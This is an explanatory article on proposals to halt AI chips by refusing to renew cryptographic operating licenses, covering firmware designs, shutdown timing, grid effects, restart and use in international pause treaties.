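# Mass non-renewal of AI chip licenses as an emergency pause or sanction

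## What is an AI chip operating license, and what would mass non-renewal mean?

Mass non-renewal of AI chip licenses is a proposed way to stop large numbers of AI chips at once. It would require chips that run only while they hold a current operating license, a cryptographically signed message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or amount of work. The issuer, the body or group of bodies whose signature makes a license valid, could halt all such chips, or all those in one country, by declining to sign new licenses. No such scheme appears to be in force, so predictions of what a mass refusal would do have to rely on researchers' published designs and on comparable cutoffs in other fields, such as banking.

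AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply power, cooling and network connections. Training builds or improves a model by running large amounts of data through it, and one training run often occupies many chips for weeks. Inference runs a finished model for its users, as when a chatbot answers a question. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes these chips as suited to both training and inference, so a license that only switches a chip on or off affects both.

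### How an operating license works

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) aims to describe the simplest licensing scheme that could work, and calls it "offline licensing." A chipmaker could deliver it as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

The license itself is a small file. It names one chip, carries a serial number and states an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the internal clock that paces a chip's operations. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but useless for forging one. The chip then goes through these steps:

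1. On starting up, the chip confirms that its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature.
2. It searches its permanent memory for a license. A license passes only if it names this chip, has a higher serial number than any license the chip has used before, grants a sensible allowance (a negative number would fail) and bears a valid signature from the regulator.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports the fact and does no computing until someone supplies a good one.
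4. If a license passes, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), a plausible speed for a data center chip, they would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. The license period, the time a chip in normal use can run on one license, would therefore be roughly a week, and a chip running continuously would use about 54 licenses a year. Switching the chip off before the license runs out forfeits any unused cycles.

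Petrie chose clock cycles over finer measures of computing work because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. The goal was also only to enable or disable a chip, not to control what it computes. A regulator using this design could not stop a chip from training models while still allowing it to serve them.

Much of the design guards against cheating. An owner might reinstall firmware from before the licensing update, so the chip needs rollback protection, a counter of permitted firmware versions that can only go up. The owner might also reuse a license, so the chip has to record used serial numbers in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years at one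 license a week, so Petrie proposes issuing larger allowances less often. For chips with no secure memory, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a new request containing random data and the regulator sign that particular request, so that an old approval would not match a new request.

Petrie concedes that a firmware-only version remains open to physical attacks, such as interference with the wires that feed the meter, but argues that these would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 data center chip already has the most important security features. On that basis, Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment, with a more secure hardware version following in two to four years. These are an outsider's rough estimates, since chipmakers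 do not publish the internal details on which the work would depend.

### Why refuse a license when a regulator could send a stop signal?

A chip that needs an operating license stops when its license runs out, so the issuer can stop it by not renewing, without having to reach the chip or know where it is. A stop signal for a chip that runs by default has to reach the chip, and the data center's owner can keep the chip running by filtering out the signal or disconnecting the building. If the owner disconnects a licensed chip, new licenses can't reach it either, and its meter keeps counting down. The owner also can't forge a new license without the issuer's private key.

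This also means the chip needs no permanent link to a regulator. Under Petrie's design, an owner whose chips have no internet connection could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator or submit them through a web portal, and load the licenses that come back. Petrie expects owners would probably prefer this to giving a regulator remote access to monitor and control their hardware.

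Non-renewal can be much slower than a stop signal. A stop signal that got through could work within seconds, whereas a refusal takes effect only when the current license and any stockpiled licenses (valid ones that the owner has received but not yet used) run out. Chips that are off by default also halt whatever the reason for a missing license, so if the issuer's own systems broke down for long enough, compliant owners' chips would halt too. Non-renewal's advantage over a stop signal holds only against owners who block messages. Someone who can falsify the meter or disable the halting mechanism can defeat either method.

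### From export control to emergency brake

In the chip trade, "license" can also mean an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad. An export license does not control whether the chip runs after delivery. If a government revokes the license, fines the seller or refuses the next order, the chips already in a foreign data center will keep working. The government may not know where those chips are. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) noted that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after sale.

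Operating licenses for AI chips entered the policy debate largely as a way to close this gap. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces such rules, asked for proposals for technical mechanisms to support them. Petrie credits the idea of operating licenses to two reports from January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote one for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*.

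CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS compares these licenses to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and says some businesses already use similar hardware licenses. As an early step, chipmakers could tie an operating license to the terms of an export license, which would make those terms somewhat enforceable after delivery. But CNAS cautioned that existing commercial versions were generally not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that the necessary engineering would take between 18 months and four years.

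Most of the refusals in these proposals are narrow. CNAS describes refusing an owner who acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement, or a user who will not take part in a legally required verification process. In Petrie's example, a regulator finds chips missing during a surprise inspection and stops licensing them. In each case the issuer has evidence about a particular owner and acts only against that owner.

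Petrie also remarks that regulators could "delay the allotment of licenses more broadly" if a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most advanced of its time, showed very dangerous capabilities. This outlines mass non-renewal, a coordinated refusal to issue new operating licenses to a large class of chips, such as all chips or all chips in one state. Petrie says little more about it and doesn't specify which organizations would decide.

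A mass refusal works the same way technically as a narrow one, because in both cases the issuer does not sign the license. But a mass refusal also stops the chips of owners who have broken no rule, so it needs a justification that does not depend on anything they did. It works only on covered chips, which have the license mechanism and stop without a valid license. Chips sold earlier would keep running unless their owners installed the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or could make it a condition of favorable treatment in future chip purchases.

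A later design would allow a more selective refusal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. This processor could block a chip that missed a regular firmware update, due, for example, every three months, and the rule-setters could adjust that interval as circumstances changed. It could also require a current license only for computations above a compute threshold, an amount of computation past which a training run is forbidden or needs approval. In principle, refusing those licenses would stop the largest training runs without affecting ordinary inference. The design is much harder to build than a firmware update, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early versions might need to have weaker security and simpler rules.

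Mass non-renewal could serve three purposes. The first is to enforce an international pause, in which governments agree to stop training more powerful models and the issuer withholds licenses so that no party can secretly continue. The second is to respond to an incident, the case in Petrie's remark, where an AI system has caused harm or shown dangerous abilities and the issuer stops chips to contain it or gain time. The third is to sanction a state by refusing licenses for chips there, in order to punish its government or change its conduct. Governments that join a pause accept the refusal in advance, but a sanctioned government has not agreed to it, and in an incident there may be no time to seek anyone's consent.

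### What exists now

The measure closest to adoption in the United States is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that concerns location checks rather than operating licenses. In early May 2025, when Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing the bill, Reuters reported that it would direct regulators to write rules on two matters. The rules would ensure that chips stayed where their export licenses allowed, and prevent chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The boot rule would have come close to an operating license, and Reuters described it as the more technically complex of the two. Ten days later, eight lawmakers introduced the bill, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) presented it as a requirement for technology that verifies location.

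The kind of location check Foster had in mind measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a secure server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, which is enough to indicate roughly which country it is in. The check does not stop the chip from working. CSIS noted that a draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and barred features that could disable a chip's functions without due process.

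The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A version dated June 28, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but it need not be electronic. Periodic on-site audits would count under the committee's March text, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). That text would also let the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after a study, and Rehman calculates that these might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passes. The clause on enhanced mechanisms does not mention operating licenses.

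The chip industry has questioned whether even location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. At the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

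By November 2026 the Chip Security Act was in the Senate's package of possible additions to the annual US defense authorization act, alongside two other bills on chip exports, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. At that point congressional leaders expected to release the defense package within days, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

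## How fast would chips stop, and what else would stop with them?

The speed of a mass refusal depends mainly on the license period. Suppose each license lasts L days, every covered chip runs continuously, and renewal dates fall evenly across the period. On the day the issuer stops signing, some chips have just renewed, some are about to expire, and the rest lie evenly in between. After t days, every chip that had less than t days left has stopped, and those chips make up t/L of the total. Until day L, the share of covered chips still running is therefore:

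1 − t/L

With a 90-day license period, half the chips would stop by day 45 and the last would stop on day 90. With a one-day period, half would stop within 12 hours and all within 24.

If an owner has stockpiled k unused L-day licenses for each chip, each chip can run for another kL days after its current license expires. No chips stop before day kL. After that, the share still running on day t is (k + 1) − t/L, which reaches zero on day (k + 1)L. With one spare 90-day license per chip, a mass refusal would stop no chips for the first three months.

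| License period | Spare licenses per chip | First chips stop | Half have stopped | All have stopped | Average running time left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 | at once | day 45 | day 90 | 45 days |
| 90 days | 1 | day 90 | day 135 | day 180 | 135 days |
| 1 day | 0 | at once | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 1 | 24 hours | 36 hours | 48 hours | 36 hours |

The last column gives the average time a chip keeps working after the order, (k + ½)L. An owner could use that time for whatever it valued most. With a 90-day license period and no spares, a company could move a forbidden training run onto the half of its chips whose licenses expire last. Those chips would all keep running for at least 45 days, long enough to finish a run with six weeks left.

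A count of chips can also understate the early disruption. Large models often run across several chips, and the consultancy Deloitte describes servers with about eight AI chips and racks with up to 72. If the chips in an eight-chip server had unrelated renewal dates, and the server's work needed all eight, the chance that it still worked after t days would be (1 − t/L)<sup>8</sup>, where L is the license period in days. With a 90-day license period, half of these servers would fail within about seven and a half days, by which time only about 8 percent of chips would have stopped. Owners could avoid this by regrouping the working chips, or by arranging for all the chips in a server to expire together.

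### What would change the curve?

The formula measures licenses in days, but Petrie's firmware design measures them in clock cycles. A chip running at half its usual clock speed would take 13.6 days instead of 6.8 to use up the sample license described earlier, though it would do no more computing in total. The sample license also has no expiry date, so an owner could switch a chip off, keep a spare license and load it months after the order. An issuer using this design could therefore limit how much computing remained after a refusal, but not when it ended. An expiry date would fix this only if the chip had a clock that its owner could not set back.

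Owners who expected a mass refusal could rush to collect licenses before it came. To limit such stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they grant more. The proof would come from device attestation, a report that the chip produces about itself and signs with its own key. If the issuer sends the next license as soon as the chip loads the current one, the owner always has one spare. Waiting until the current license has almost run out removes the spare, but then a short delay in the post or the network will stop the chip.

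Chips without the license mechanism would keep running. If a fraction c of all chips had the mechanism, and owners held no spares, the share of all chips still running would be 1 − ct/L until it reached 1 − c, where it would stay. With 60 percent coverage, 40 percent of chips would run indefinitely.

It could take years for a large share of chips to have hardware off-switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists them among the mechanisms that still need research and development. It also repeats an estimate that, once leading chip firms had finished that work, sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. Rapid growth in the number of chips might shorten the wait. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling, and every new chip had an off-switch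 from some date on, older chips would provide a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Those older chips would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had on that date.

### A design with licenses that last for days

The most detailed hardware proposal describes an off-switch that would act much faster than a 90-day license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops performing it when its allowance runs out. To defeat the switch, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100.

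To renew its license, a block sends out a request containing a random number, as in the firmware design's fallback for chips without secure memory. The issuer then signs a license that works only for that request. Every computing operation reduces the block's allowance by one. Each new license adds to whatever allowance remains, so the issuer would have to ration licenses to stop owners from building up a large allowance on the chip.

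The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. Any chip that lost power or restarted for maintenance during a mass refusal would therefore stop at once and stay stopped, so chips would stop faster overall than the formula predicts.

Petrie recommends that licenses stay valid long enough ("e.g., days") for owners to restore contact with the issuer if the network fails. Emergency routes could include satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block receives two licenses a day. If a chip kept a three-day allowance and topped it up twice a day, it would always have between two and a half and three days left. A mass refusal would then stop no chips for two and a half days and stop all of them over the following 12 hours.

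If a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and each block needed two licenses a day, the issuer would have to produce two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Owners would depend on the issuer to keep up that rate without a long interruption and to protect its signing keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would be permanently disabled, so Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several places.

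Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner in an emergency but make them more vulnerable to outages, because a chip stops when its license expires, whether the issuer has failed or is withholding renewal. If owners have no spare licenses, an outage lasting d days stops d/L of the chips, where L is the license period in days. A 12-hour outage would stop half of all chips on one-day licenses, but only 0.6 percent of chips on 90-day licenses. Spare licenses or early top-ups protect owners from outages, but each extra day of protection delays an emergency stop by a day. For example, a reserve that kept a hospital's chips running during a three-day outage would also let a forbidden training run continue for the first three days of a crisis.

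### Which work would stop?

Mass refusal to renew simple on/off licenses would stop a bank's fraud detection or a hospital's software for reading scans along with a forbidden training run. The harm therefore depends on what people use AI chips for, and estimates of that are rough.

Inference probably uses more computing than training. Deloitte predicted that inference would take up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. These figures should be treated with caution because the only source given for them is a World Economic Forum article from January 2025. The International Energy Agency similarly found in its 2026 report, as quoted in the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*, that AI energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference."

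The companies that train the most advanced models divide their computing differently. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At all three developers Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax), the final training runs that produce finished models were a small part of research and development spending. Most of the rest went to experiments, which an order to pause AI development might or might not be intended to stop.

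Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Likely uses for the rest include smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, image and audio generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. If an order meant to halt a few very large training runs applied to every covered chip, it would stop all these uses too.

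Some of these losses would matter far more than others. A social media feed could fall back on a simpler ranking method, but a hospital that had reorganized its work around AI might struggle to return to its old methods within a day. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes AI computing clusters as increasingly part of the infrastructure that modern economies depend on. The consulting firm BCG (2026) notes that users as different as call centers, banks and hospitals often share digital infrastructure concentrated in the same place. There appears to be no published estimate of how many AI chips serve hospitals, banks or emergency services, so nobody can yet say how many lives or how much money a mass refusal would put at risk.

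Most ordinary computing, such as a bank's ledger or a hospital's patient records, runs on general-purpose processors that AI chip licenses would not affect. But these systems may have features that use an AI model in a distant data center, and the people who run them may not know which chips that model uses. A slow wind-down would give them time to find out and let cloud companies reserve their remaining chips for their most important customers, but a one-day license would leave almost no time for either.

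### Could the issuer spare essential services?

Each license names a particular chip, so an issuer could renew the licenses for some chips and refuse others. The simplest way is to choose by owner. For example, a hospital group that runs its own AI servers could keep getting licenses while an AI developer did not.

AI chips are often used by someone other than their owner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Refusing to renew Amazon's licenses would cut off the hospitals and banks among its customers as well as Anthropic, but renewing them would let Anthropic keep using Amazon's chips. To cut off only Anthropic, the issuer would need to know which customer was using each chip and trust the cloud company not to move customers around. Ansari rates identity checks on cloud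 customers as achievable in the near term, but notes that a customer refused by one company can split its work among several others or move it abroad.

The issuer could instead decide which licenses to renew based on what the chips are used for. Petrie suggests that license applications could include the owner, the location and the intended use. But a licensed chip works at full power on anything its owner runs. An exemption for chips declared as used for inference would therefore rely on the owner's word, unless someone checked what the chips were doing.

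OpenAI's growth shows how much computing an exemption for inference could leave running. According to Epoch AI, the company had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. If half of the 2025 total was serving users, the exemption would have left about 0.95 GW running. If OpenAI had secretly switched those chips to training, it would have had more computing for forbidden work than it had for all purposes a year earlier.

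Inspectors could look for signs of training. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody was trying to hide anything in those tests, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise. Even with honest owners, an error rate of one in twenty would produce many false alarms in a large exempted fleet. Training and inference are also hard to separate, because a developer can run inference on a finished model to write training data for the next one.

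Exempt chips could also be made less useful for training. One proposal that Ansari describes would let chips exchange data quickly only within a small approved group and limit connections outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second. Such a group might serve a model to users but be too poorly connected to other chips for a very large training run. Chips with this built-in limit do not yet exist, and training methods that need less communication are improving. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

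A chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its license expired. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. An owner could still save data and run basic checks, but a hospital with a single eight-chip server would have less than a tenth of one chip's normal output. Essential services would need a higher guaranteed minimum, but raising it would also leave more computing power for anyone evading the order.

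Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective design that would require a license only for computations above a threshold. This would reduce these problems because ordinary inference would need no exemption. Until such chips are common, the issuer has to choose between stopping a lot of harmless work and leaving a lot of computing unsupervised.

### What would happen to the power grid?

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a lot of demand disappears suddenly, generators briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Operators then have to cut generation and adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. Power Magazine points out that generators already running at their minimum output have no room to cut further.

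Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, has already had several sudden drops in data center demand. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data center demand dropped off the grid, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a 2025 review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

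The data centers' own protective systems caused the drop. Many of these systems count voltage disturbances and switch the building to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third disturbance and did not return for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Operators also had to lower the voltage, but NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level.

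A much larger drop followed on July 22, 2026, when another line failed in the same region. The grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand, the most in the history of PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. When the first data centers disconnected, the voltage rose so high that a second group disconnected too. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to grid power within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

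These events are useful evidence about the grid, because a data center moving to backup power affects the grid in much the same way as its chips stopping. They are not evidence about lost services, since the data centers could keep working on backup power.

If licenses expired at evenly spread times, refusing to renew them would reduce demand far more gently than either event did. The largest data center cluster in the region, in Loudoun County, has a peak demand of about 4,250 MW, according to figures presented with Wharton's. If all of that demand came from chips on one-day licenses and fell to zero as they expired, it would drop by about 177 MW an hour, or 3 MW a minute. In July 2026, the first wave alone removed 2,970 MW almost at once. With 90-day licenses, Loudoun County's demand would fall by only 47 MW a day. The actual declines would be smaller, since idle chips and their buildings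 still use some power.

If an issuer set every license to expire at midnight, thousands of megawatts of power demand could vanish within seconds, and the July 2026 event suggests that the first drop could set off others. The issuer could avoid this by giving chips in the same region different expiry times. This wouldn't require a longer license period, so the last chip would stop no later.

### How would chips restart?

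The issuer would end a mass refusal by signing licenses again. Under the firmware design, it could send each owner a file. Under Petrie's embedded design, every block would first have to generate a new random number and send it to the issuer, because any chip that had powered off would have an allowance of zero. A signing system built to supply each block twice a day would need about 12 hours to send every block one license, unless it had spare capacity. Data centers without a network connection would take longer, since someone would have to carry the requests out and the licenses back.

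When the chips restarted, the grid would face the opposite problem as gigawatts of demand returned. NERC warns that how fast large users reconnect matters as much as how fast power plants change their output, and recommends that operating agreements limit reconnection speed. Restarting chips in stages would slow the return of demand and let the issuer put hospitals and other essential users first.

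If the issuer restarted chips quickly by renewing every license on the same day for the same length of time, all the licenses would expire together. If the issuer was refusing licenses at that point, or its systems were down, every chip would stop at once. A refusal ordered earlier would stop no chips until then, which could take up to a full license period. The issuer could spread out the expiry dates again by varying the length of the first licenses, from a few days to the full period.

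Services that only run finished models could resume soon after their chips did, since they would just need to reload the model. A training run, however, builds up its results over weeks, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and the other data needed to continue. Deloitte warns that the failure of one key component during a long run could destroy all the work so far, but that should happen only if the developer has no usable checkpoint. If a checkpoint is saved every hour, an unexpected stop would lose half an hour of training on average. An owner can also work out when a license will run out and save a checkpoint just before.

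A mass refusal would interrupt a training run without destroying it, because the developer could continue from a saved checkpoint once licensing resumed. The developer could also copy the checkpoint to chips without a license mechanism and continue training there during the refusal.

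## Could non-renewal enforce an international pause on AI training?

Governments that agreed to pause AI training would each want assurance that the others had stopped. An issuer that withheld operating licenses could provide some of that assurance, because a covered chip can't train anything without a license, wherever it is. A pause agreed in advance could also tolerate a wind-down of days or weeks. But withholding licenses wouldn't stop chips outside the licensing scheme, and since no such scheme appears to be in force, a pause that began today would start with no covered chips.

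### The case for a "pause button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues directly for using licenses to enforce an international pause. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button," a set of technical and legal controls that would prevent anyone from training a model above a compute threshold. One of the eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

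Al Ramiah and colleagues' version of offline licensing works much like Petrie's, except that a national regulator or treaty body sets each chip's allowance in computing operations instead of clock cycles. The issuer might approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them when the risk rises. Like Petrie, they value this approach because a refusal would affect chips already installed, even in a data center with no internet connection. They cite as a precedent Intel's On Demand program, which activates extra features on processors after sale, though CNAS's doubts about the security of commercial licenses would apply here too.

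They do not expect licenses to work alone. They rate the tamper resistance of a firmware version as low and warn that cheaters might forge licenses. Their plan also needs a way to track chips and customers, and laws that limit chip production and exports. They argue that the plan would fail if any of these parts were missing.

Counting operations is no better than counting clock cycles at separating training from other work. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its developer spreads it over 10,000 chips. Each chip contributes 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about as many as it would perform serving a chatbot's users for the same months at the same rate. An issuer that allowed enough operations for the chatbot would also have allowed enough for the training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that fixed caps on each chip have a version of this problem, because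 a developer can split a large run into small pieces.

### How licenses rank among the alternatives

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues dozens of ways to check compliance and estimates how feasible each one is. It assumes the opponent is a government that has physical access to the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on evading the rules.

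Against that opponent, they rate the feasibility of firmware-based operating licenses as medium and estimate that development would take one to three years. They consider such licenses "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" on current chips, though security cameras or other means of revealing tampering might make them effective. Petrie was more optimistic about the firmware design, partly because physical attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That difficulty might well deter a smuggler, but a government could set up a workshop and train staff to attack the chips one by one.

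A much cruder method in the catalogue is to unplug the data center from its main and backup power. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible in less than a year. Inspectors could confirm it by measuring the building's power use, or perhaps with thermal imaging. Another option is to unplug only the AI chips, and cameras could show that the chips were out of their racks.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include firmware-based licensing: the Pause Button paper, Scher and Thiergart's catalogue, and a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

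### What would licenses add to inspections?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed alternative, a draft treaty for a pause that could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the pause, because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

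The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Member states would find their AI chips and gather them into monitored sites, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Outside those sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing AI models. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

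Powering off chips at a monitored site has large advantages over non-renewal, so licenses add little while inspectors are there. Powering off works on chips of any age and does not depend on a secret key or on the security of the chips' firmware.

The licenses would matter more if the inspectors had to leave. A government that expelled the inspectors could turn the electricity back on the same day, but it could not renew the licenses without the issuer's signature. It would have to defeat the mechanism on each chip or find a flaw that worked on all of them, which would give the other governments at least some time to respond. This holds only if the government can't produce valid signatures by itself, which depends on who holds the signing keys.

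Licenses could also make inspections less burdensome. Scher and Thiergart note that with sufficiently tamper-resistant chips, a regulator might not need to know where each chip was. Scher and colleagues want member states to develop secure on-chip mechanisms after the pause begins, so that more chips can do permitted work with fewer inspections. It probably makes sense for inspectors to start a pause with existing hardware and for licenses to help maintain it years later, when newer chips have the mechanism built in.

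Simple licenses suit a slowdown less well than a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing frontier AI, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies could show they were slowing down by logging how they use their chips and letting auditors check the logs. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing spent on making AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. With extra safeguards, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Every chip keeps running under this plan, so an issuer would have no reason to refuse licenses unless a company failed its audit.

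### Chips reported missing

An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't examine chips that a government says it no longer has. Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise this problem when discussing firmware updates in *Part III*, the last report in a series on secure AI hardware. An owner might claim that some chips were lost in transit when they were in a secret data center.

License records could make that lie less useful. An issuer could stop signing licenses for any chip that a government reported lost, burned or stolen, and show the other governments that it had signed none for those chips since the report. Once the old licenses ran out, a chip that was still intact would be useless. This follows from Petrie's design, although no published proposal appears to set it out in full.

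The other governments would need to know that the issuer's records were complete, because an issuer could sign a license and leave it off the list. Aarne and Petrie suggest a remedy for secretly signed firmware updates that could also apply to licenses. The signing key would stay inside a secure device that numbered everything it signed in sequence, so leaving a license off the list would create a gap in the numbers. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

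Even a complete list would show only that the missing chips had no new licenses, and they might still have old ones. Suppose 5,000 H100s disappeared, each with a full license of the kind in Petrie's example, which lasts 6.8 days. At a realistic training speed (calculated below), they could perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before the licenses ran out, slightly more than the treaty would allow for a single run. The thieves would also have unlimited time to tamper with the chips, out of view of the cameras that Scher and Thiergart want to make up for the weaknesses of firmware licenses. A license record would therefore be good evidence against a careless owner but much weaker evidence against a government with a hardware laboratory.

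### How much hardware could escape?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing a pause into three problems, and licenses help with each to a different degree.

- **Preventing escape from the control regime** means making sure that known, monitored chips do no forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten place licenses here, along with inspectors and cameras. They expect this problem to be solvable, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site if all else fails.
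- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition** means getting every new chip into the regime. This also looks feasible for now, because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could require these firms to build in a license mechanism.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Licenses can't locate a chip, but they could make a hidden one useless if it had the mechanism.

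Hidden chips are the hardest problem because the existing stock is so large. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

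Of the 20.2 million, 78 percent have known owners, but Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, locates only about 15 percent. Even if governments somehow installed a license mechanism on every chip with a known owner, the other 22 percent would keep running through a mass refusal, however short the license period.

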